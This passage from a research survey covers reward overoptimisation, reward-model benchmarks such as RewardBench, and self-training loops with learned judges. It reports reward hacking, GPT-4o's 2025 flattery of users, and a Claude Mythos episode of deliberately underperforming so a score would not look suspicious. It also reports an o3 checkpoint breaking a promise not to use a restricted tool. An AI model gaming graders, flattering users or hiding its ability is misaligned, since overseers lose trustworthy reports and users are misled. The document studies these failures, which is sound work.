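The evaluator puts the captions in the right order, but it overrates B relative to A and C. Switching from a generator that writes A half the time and C half the time to one that always writes B raises the average score from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the average quality from 1.5 to 1. Because a generator can mix outputs in any proportion, any such distortion will make the average score rank some pair of mixtures in the wrong order.

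The theorem shows that the harmful switch is possible, but not that training will make it. In this example, a generator that maximised the score without restriction would always write C, which is also the best caption. The harm appears if C is hard to produce reliably, so that writing B is the easiest way to raise the score. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable scores can exist when the developer considers only a finite set of generators. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, much as Moser and colleagues' result does for automatic gates, but it does not determine how much a given amount of optimisation will reduce quality.

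### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured that loss in an experiment whose design later work followed. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model and tracked the gold score.

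The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, then

best-of-n: gain in quality = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d · (a − b · log d)

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence with the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to the true value when each possible output is very unlikely, as with long answers. They chose the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that its predictions held up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

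The constants a and b depend on the evaluator. In the bell-curve example, optimisation under a KL penalty would raise quality in direct proportion to d, so b would be zero. Gao and colleagues interpret a shortfall in a as regressional Goodhart. They attribute b, which causes the eventual decline, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the outputs away from those the evaluator was trained on.

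If the curves held far enough past the peak, the whole gain would also disappear. For best-of-n, this would happen at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 1,000 outputs per prompt, a developer would need about 50 billion to lose the whole gain, so the amount of sampling required provides some protection. For reinforcement learning, the gain would disappear at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer could therefore lose the whole gain by training for less than three times as long as it takes to reach the peak.

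Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak quality than best-of-n, but it moved much further in KL divergence from the original generator for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare two methods, though it is useful for measuring how hard one method has optimised.

Larger evaluators were more robust. The constants changed smoothly as the number of parameters grew, and for reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same while b shrank. Training on more comparisons also raised the peak and narrowed the gap between the two scores, though less regularly. However, training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once.

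A larger generator did not exploit the evaluator any more than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter generator started at a higher quality and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is reassuring, but Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, both small by current standards.

The KL penalty kept the generator closer to its starting point, but at any given distance quality was no higher than without the penalty, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

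The gold evaluator is itself a reward model, which makes the experiment simpler than real training. If it shared a weakness with the smaller models, such as scoring confident answers too highly, exploiting that weakness would count as an improvement. The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the human choices that the gold evaluator learned from. Real overoptimisation could therefore begin earlier than it does in these curves.

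### What later experiments added

Overoptimisation still occurs when a generator is trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in measured quality and may have made it worse, so the generators were exploiting more than length.

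The same pattern appears in tasks where answers are right or wrong, so quality can be measured directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered questions about a generator's solutions, and its answers determined the generator's reward. Accuracy rose at first and later collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the generator had learned to write wrong solutions that led the model to answer "Yes". Using known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

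Gao's curves describe averages over many prompts, which can hide failures on individual ones. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, followed 1,920 changes in individual outputs between saved versions of a small model and classified them by whether the learned reward and two language-model judges' scores went up or down. The taxonomy separates these outcomes:

- The reward rises and the judges' scores fall, which is reward hacking.
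- The reward and the judges' scores both fall, which is a collapse of training.
- The learned reward fails to reflect an improvement that the judges find.
- The judges disagree with each other, so the apparent change depends on which one the developer uses.

In 3 of 12 settings, Abahana found reward hacking on individual outputs that did not show in the averages. A simple statistical model could partly predict this reward hacking. Given one change that would turn out to be reward hacking and one that wouldn't, it rated the first as more likely to be reward hacking 82% of the time. A developer might use such a warning to stop training or collect human ratings, though the training and judges in this study were very different from those in a large production system.

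Under aggressive reinforcement learning, 14.5% of the changes were reward hacking. Lowering the reward where the evaluator was uncertain reduced this to about 11%. These figures are consistent with a drop from 37 to 28 or 29 cases out of 256, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### Using several reward models

As with image preference models, averaging several reward models for text cancels only the errors they don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much protection averaging gives. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random starting point and the sample of text. They turned each into five reward models that differed only in random seed, and repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes.

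On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different initial training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Optimising a generator against one of them increased the disagreement, and the others gave much lower scores to the outputs it scored highest. The human comparisons evidently left many scores undetermined, and each model generalised differently.

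Groups of five reward models were more robust than single ones. The best groups combined models with different initial training, because models with the same initial training shared many errors. Some reward hacking remained even with these groups. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and an assistant trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Averaging the scores did not correct these habits because every model in the group gave high scores to them.

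In the selection example, suppose half of the error variance is specific to each reward model and half is common to all of them. Choosing the best of 100 outputs then gives a quality of 1.8 with one model and 2.0 with five, and the quality stays below 2.05 however many are averaged. If none of the error were shared, five models would reach 2.3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that averaging approaches the result of training on true quality if the models' errors cancel, but not if the models share them.

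### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

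The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights could be enough to make training encourage flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 1 point and raises its predicted user rating by 3. If the user rating has a weight of 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by −1 + 0.6, or −0.4, so training discourages it. If the weight is 0.5, the change is −1 + 1.5, or +0.5, so training encourages flattery in every conversation where it has these effects. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but the example shows how a signal that is useful at a low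 weight can become harmful at a higher one, even if it remains just as accurate.

Before release, the model did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not use a test specifically for flattery when deciding whether to release a model, and it released this one because of the positive results from users.

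The trial was a poor check on this error because it measured immediate approval, as the reward did. A person who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The experts, who were right, judged something other than immediate approval. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment separating their effects, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

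### From exploiting errors to seeking approval

A generator can learn to flatter without representing the reward, because flattering answers score well and training makes them more common. A capable model might instead infer how its output will be graded and aim for a high grade. It could then exploit the evaluator's mistakes on tasks it has never practised, because it would no longer need to discover each mistake by trial and error.

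Some models already reason about their graders. According to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, the model once gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of how common this is, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

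Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing what models believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. The test works as follows:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented articles and papers which describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
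3. Train the other copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The team avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. They also needed the opposing authority, because without it a model that had read about the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing.

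In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

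The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could look more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed about the grader. On coding tasks, where the documents described harmless style preferences, later versions also tended to favour the grader more over users and developers. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to instructions in general.

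This training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The test seems to measure what it should. When the team trained models to please a particular authority, the test generally identified which one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted much less. According to Højmark and colleagues' post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), this difference matched Redwood's view of how deeply each model had learned to cheat.

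The trend may depend on the model and the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. vigji did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

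The variety of the training tasks could explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

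Simplified arithmetic shows why variety in practice tasks could matter. Suppose a model has 2,000 practice sessions, and each one multiplies the odds of any successful strategy by 1.01 relative to unsuccessful ones. Suppose also that a general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts out a million times rarer than a trick that works on only one task. If every session uses the same task, the odds of both grow about 440 million times, so the habit stays a million times rarer than the trick. If the sessions are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's trick succeeds in only 20 sessions and its odds grow about 1.2 times, while the habit succeeds in all 2,000 and overtakes every trick.

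In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. The threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Real training is more complicated because a general strategy may take more reasoning or work less well than a specialised trick. Variety also favours another general strategy, doing what the user wants, which earns the same reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader is accurate.

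A developer who finds that a generator has learned a trick on one kind of task would normally add tasks on which the trick fails. That works against a fixed trick, but a model that seeks the grader's approval can adapt to each new task and keep its high score. Only tasks where the grader's rewards differ from the developer's aims would distinguish this model from one that pursues those aims, and training on those tasks favours the model that seeks approval.

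## Does accuracy on test pairs predict results in training?

The most direct way to compare reward models is to train a generator against each one and see which generator improves most. That is expensive, so developers usually consult a benchmark that measures how often each reward model scores the better answer higher. Accuracy on these benchmarks predicts best-of-n results fairly well, but it predicts reinforcement learning results much less well, because training against a very accurate reward model can still improve the generator very little.

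### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark, in March 2024. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, which often differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug or a false statement. The announcement lists four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

Scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports 95.0 for INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The paper also says that the makers of Skywork, a popular training set, removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Some reward models may therefore have scored well partly because their training data overlapped with the test.

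*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". In a sixth category, each prompt has several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green.

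INF-ORM scored only 76.5 on the new test. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best result in 2025, 84.1, but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

General language models have since done well on an easier form of the test. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, split each item into three pairs and dropped the category with several right answers. GPT-5 chose correctly on 93.4% of the pairs. That figure isn't comparable with 84.1, because one wrong pair is enough to fail a four-answer item. If GPT-5's mistakes all fell on different items, it would pick the right answer from four only 80% of the time.

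### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts best-of-n results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, generated 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship between its own scores and best-of-n results in code and mathematics.

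The 0.87 correlation may not hold for stronger generators. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak one, because stronger models got so many answers right that choosing among 16 of them hardly mattered. The correlation may also not hold for personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its scores and best-of-n results, but this appears to be based on just six reward models, too few to support a firm conclusion.

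For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained the same generator against 17 reward models. Four of them show what happened:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, highest benchmark score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu-based, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu-based, mediocre | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately bad | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

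The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. Before training, the generator scored 54.1 on the tasks in the final column. The reward model with the best benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but training against it barely improved the generator.

Nine of the 17 reward models were reasonably good, came from the same family as the generator and had learned from prompts like those used to train it. Their RewardBench 2 scores ran from 49.8 to 68.7, but the generators they trained all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. In the published figures for these nine, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-16 results and −0.26 with reinforcement learning results. A very low score does indicate that training is likely to go badly, but above that level a developer could not have used the score to choose among these reward models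 for training.

Model family mattered much more. The generator and the Llama-based reward models share a base model, but different companies fine-tuned them. The generator trained poorly with all three Llama-based reward models, and trying a second KL penalty setting didn't help. These three scored highest on both RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so those benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's data and training method to a model from the generator's own family.

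### Accurate evaluators that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how accuracy and teaching can come apart. Suppose a generator writes four outputs equally often, and two evaluators score them:

| Output | True quality | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| X | 1 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Y | 2 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
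| Z | 3 | 0.53 | 0.8 |

Evaluator A orders all six pairs correctly. B gets two of them wrong, so its accuracy is 67%.

When a simple generator has four equally likely outputs, reinforcement learning changes each output's probability in proportion to the difference between its score and the average score. If one update changes each probability by a tenth of that difference, training with A raises the probability of Z from 25% to 25.15% and average quality from 1.5 to 1.505. With B, the less accurate evaluator, the four probabilities become 22%, 20%, 30% and 28%, and average quality rises to 1.64, which is 28 times the improvement with A.

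A is still better for picking the best of the four outputs, because only their order matters. A ranks Z first, while B ranks Y first. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate evaluator is always optimal for best-of-n, which fits the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found. A would also give the better result if training went on long enough, since the output B scores highest has a quality of only 2.

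Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, the variance of an evaluator's scores over the generator's own outputs. It is 0.000125 for A and 0.17 for B. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, and the real delay can be longer. Multiplying A's scores by a constant would fix the problem in this example. But A's scores might already vary widely on other prompts, where the same multiplication could make training unstable. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale, so the differences in variance weren't just differences in units.

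In one experiment, a generator with 2.8 billion parameters was trained against six reward models, with another reward model standing in for human judgement. Five of the six had been trained on different mixtures of the generator's own outputs and other models' outputs. The sixth ranked all outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores, and true quality rose much more slowly with it than with the less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance (how much a reward model's scores differ between outputs) and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

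The sixth reward model, which the team built to be both accurate and slow, strongly affects the negative figure because there are so few points. The figure therefore doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. The imperfect reward models did well early on, but quality levelled off sooner with them and could eventually fall.

### Different generators need different evaluators

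Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. For example, an evaluator might separate good essays from excellent ones but give every poor essay about the same score. It could help train a strong writer but would be nearly useless for a weak one, whose scores would barely vary.

Razin and colleagues found this dependence with four public reward models and several generators from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that raised true quality most varied with the generator. High variance alone wasn't enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every generator and raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. A single leaderboard therefore can't rank reward models correctly for every developer. A mismatch between reward model and generator might also help explain the poor results of the Llama-based reward models.

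### Asking people about the trained models

Before these results, Frick, Li and colleagues had tried to tie a benchmark directly to human opinion of trained models (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human choices between chatbot answers, plus 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

To validate it, the team had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked a winning and a losing answer for every prompt, and the team trained a copy of that model on each set of labels by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model was which, casting 12,190 votes.

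The best trained model would beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, finished last. Accuracy on the human choices predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

With only nine models, the true correlation behind the measured 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures to find the best, which makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. They picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which makes it harder for that benchmark to show a positive relationship. A positive result for accuracy still makes sense here, because their training method used only the order in which a reward model ranked the answers. Bunched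 scores would therefore not have hurt an evaluator like A.

### Tests beyond average accuracy

When Frick and colleagues used each reward model's scores on its weakest kinds of prompt instead of its average score, the correlation with human votes rose to 0.80. That is a tiny difference with nine models, but it fits their explanation that a generator can exploit a weakness in any one area, which an average can hide.

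Perturbation tests check for such weaknesses by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers, and in its hard version the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. According to figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9 on the easy version and 42.1 on the hard one, worse than guessing. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 97.6 and 93.5, so newer training has largely removed this weakness. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, however, a reward model's average RM-Bench score predicted reinforcement learning results no better than its RewardBench 2 score did.

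Another kind of test rewords the text or adds typing errors without changing its meaning. VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* mentions one such test, reWordBench, from researchers at Meta. Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. If replacing "use" with "utilise" raises a score, a generator can earn a higher score by making that swap without improving anything. This makes the test worth running, but it doesn't show that the results predict which reward model will train the best generator.

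A developer can also measure accuracy on the generator's own outputs. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on other models' outputs was right on 76.2% of pairs from those models but only 58.7% of pairs from the generator. Reward models with this pattern trained the generator poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, although an ordinary benchmark would have ranked them highly.

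Accuracy on the highest-scoring outputs is a more demanding test. Frick and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per prompt and tracked the true quality of the one each reward model scored highest. On a programming benchmark, the top-scoring answer got worse for many reward models as the number of answers grew, a small-scale version of the overoptimisation curve. These measures predicted the human votes less well than plain accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues suggest they may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

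*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how accuracy counts mistakes. Evaluator B puts W and X in the wrong order, but both score below the generator's average, so training discourages both and the mistake does little harm. Its mistake about Y and Z matters more, because B gives its highest score to the wrong output. Counting the W and X pair as correct raises B's accuracy from 67% to 83%.

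Some of a reward model's errors help training. If a generator often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one, rewarding the mediocre answer can keep it writing that answer for a long time, while scoring that answer too low pushes it towards the excellent one. In tests with 13 reward models and four generators, adjusted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

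Lai and colleagues report the strongest predictor so far, which is whether a judge reaches correct verdicts for good reasons. They began with two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. A generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. On one of the benchmarks, RRM-32B gave bad reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, such as praising bullet points in a reply whose real merit was sympathy. Qwen3-14B did so for 40%.

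Across the judges tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with training results, depending on the benchmark. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reason for it was also sound. Much of this difference comes from the one judge that caused the collapse. Among the six other judges with published training results, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference reasons and decided which judges' reasons matched them, so judges may score higher on the stricter measure partly because they reason like Gemini.

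## Systems trained on their own grades

Comparisons of reward models usually cover one training run. A self-improvement loop repeats the training, so each round starts from outputs that have already passed the evaluator. Premise 4, that the evaluator's judgements stay accurate on the trained model's new outputs, must therefore hold in every round.

### Repeated selection by a fixed judge

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain a persuasive error and 40% contain a plain one. A judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 90% of the persuasive errors and 10% of the plain errors. A developer trains the model on the accepted answers, and the trained model reproduces their mix exactly. The same judge then filters the new answers, and so on:

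| Rounds of training | Right | Persuasive error | Plain error | Judge's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 59% | 33% | 7% | 78% |
| 2 | 61% | 38% | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% | 0% | 84% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | 0% | 84% |

Accuracy rises while there are plain errors left to remove. After that, each round mainly multiplies the ratio of persuasive errors to right answers by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Persuasive errors outnumber right answers after six rounds. Accuracy falls below its starting point after ten rounds and drops to 16% after twenty, while the judge's approval rate keeps rising.

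The judge's acceptance rate for each kind of answer stays the same, but the mix of wrong answers changes, so the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 37% before training to 75% after one round and 88% after two. It accepts only 80% of right answers, so filtering raises accuracy for the first two rounds and lowers it after that. A developer who tested the judge before training would have found it useful.

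After t rounds, the share of each kind of answer is proportional to

original share × (acceptance rate)^t

The kind of answer with the highest acceptance rate therefore eventually takes over, however rare it was at first. If the judge accepted 79% of persuasive errors instead of 90%, right answers would take over instead. At exactly 80%, accuracy would level off at 67%.

### Where repeated selection leads

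Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). They were considering services such as Midjourney, which shows users four images for a prompt and lets them enlarge a favourite. The enlarged images have gone into a public dataset, JourneyDB, on which developers can train new generators. Such a loop can form through the web without anyone planning it.

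In their model, users choose one of K outputs with probabilities that depend on a reward r, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. When K is very large, one round of choosing and retraining gives

new probability = old probability × exp(r) / average of exp(r)

The factor exp(r) takes the place of the acceptance rate. After t rounds, the result matches ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, a weak penalty, so a loop can optimise very strongly even if each round optimises only weakly. A small K slows this, since one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K.

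Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The loop stops only when all outputs have the same reward, the highest that the original generator could reach. The only loss is variety if r is the considered judgement of the people the developer cares about, but if r comes from a learned evaluator, the loop ends with the outputs that evaluator overrates most.

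Adding reference data in every round prevents this complete takeover. Suppose the developer in the first example draws half of each training set from the original model's unfiltered answers. Accuracy then settles at about 49% and persuasive errors at about 30%. This accuracy is higher than the original 40%, but well below the 61% that the loop reached without mixing before it declined. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing keeps the generator within a bounded distance of the reference data while still raising the reward.

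Mixing in real data offers less protection if someone manipulates the choices. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator trained on honest choices produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of ten classes. When attackers altered the choices, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the training loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people's preferences as changing with the generated material rather than staying fixed, which adds a risk that the preferences drift. It also proposes a way to choose which reference data to add, and how much, to steer where the loop settles.

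In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for models that estimate true values rather than please users. They used linear regression, in which a model learns a set of weights from data. A verifier has an imperfect estimate of the weights, expressed as a range, and accepts only data points consistent with it. They proved that repeated retraining on accepted synthetic data can move the model's weights to the centre of that range. A stricter verifier makes the weights converge faster, but to the same point.

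A numerical example shows why early gains can reverse. The true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's initial estimate is 8. If each round halves the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 within two rounds, then climbs towards 1. A model that started at 9.5 would end up less accurate than it began, with its error going from 0.5 to nearly 1.

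Yi and colleagues trained a small generator on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching a distance of 21.2 from real images on a standard measure where lower is better. A generator trained directly on 60,000 real images scored 17.6. The best verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so its filtering gave the generator information from images it had never been trained on. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains or made the generator worse. Without filtering, quality fell severely.

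### How good the judge has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a verifier must be for one round of training to succeed. They considered a task with two possible labels, where a model labels unlimited data and a verifier keeps a share a of the right labels and a share b of the wrong ones. A new classifier trained on what remains becomes perfect if the error rate of the original labels is below

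a / (a + b)

and learns the opposite of every label if the error rate is above it. A judge that accepts 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones could cope with a labeller that was wrong up to 73% of the time. Without filtering, the limit is 50%.

The limit is generous because such a classifier averages over many examples, so it needs only a majority of the labels to be right. A language model that learns to write answers is more likely to reproduce the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data. In the first example, 59% of the accepted answers were right, and the trained model was right 59% of the time.

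Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a harder task, computing the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of five-by-five matrices. Their generator, a small network trained on 200,000 examples, was correct to within 1% for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

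A new network trained on 10 million of these unfiltered outputs, 50 times the size of the original dataset, performed worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. An imperfect filter also helped if it kept all the right answers and no more than about half of the wrong ones.

In a second experiment, self-selection seemed to work. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise the whole set. The model improved when it was then trained on the summaries it rated most probable. Selecting summaries with Llama 3, a better summariser, worked about as well as choosing at random. But Llama 2 was choosing among articles as well as summaries, and it tended to keep the ones that were easy to learn from. The articles were also real and mostly new to it, so the model was still learning from outside data.

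### How fast the gains run out

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, fitted equations to the levelling-off that researchers see in practice. They measured a model's uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. S is the average uncertainty of its ordinary answers, and V is that of the answers it selects as best from 16 attempts. The equations assume that the gap between them drives both down:

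rate of change of S = −α · (k · (S − V) − c)

rate of change of V = −β · (k · (S − V) − c)

Here α, β, k and c are constants, and α is larger than β because ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the total fall in S is

α / (α − β) × (initial gap − final gap)

If training didn't improve the selected answers, β would be zero and the model could improve only by the initial gap between its ordinary and selected answers. If the selected answers improved half as fast as the ordinary ones, the total gain would be twice that gap.

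The curves were a good fit for ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems it trained on rose from 30.3% to 43.9% on MATH and from 73.4% to 87.7% on GSM8K. However, a model that always gave one wrong answer with full confidence would have an uncertainty of zero, so the equations can describe a loop that is levelling off but can't be used to predict whether it is about to collapse.

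Sun and colleagues also found signs that the model's answers became less varied. After training, it was more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts but slightly less likely to produce one within many. Adding 3,000 answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.6 points for Phi-4-mini and 2.3 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with self-training alone. On GSM8K, the same addition made no difference for Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.2 points. Adding the outside answers early or late made little difference, as long as the model had time to learn from them.

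### Models that judge their own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, is the best-known early attempt to train a general assistant on its own grades. In each of three rounds, Llama 2 70B wrote answers, judged them and learned from the resulting preferences by direct preference optimisation. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, describe the benchmark gains as significant. But three rounds may be too few to reveal a decline. In the worked example, accuracy after three rounds is still 18 points above its starting level.

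In one early case where longer training against a model's verdicts went wrong, a language model earned a reward whenever a second model answered "yes" when asked if the first model's output was good. The first model learned to write "yes" over and over, because the second model then answered "yes" too.

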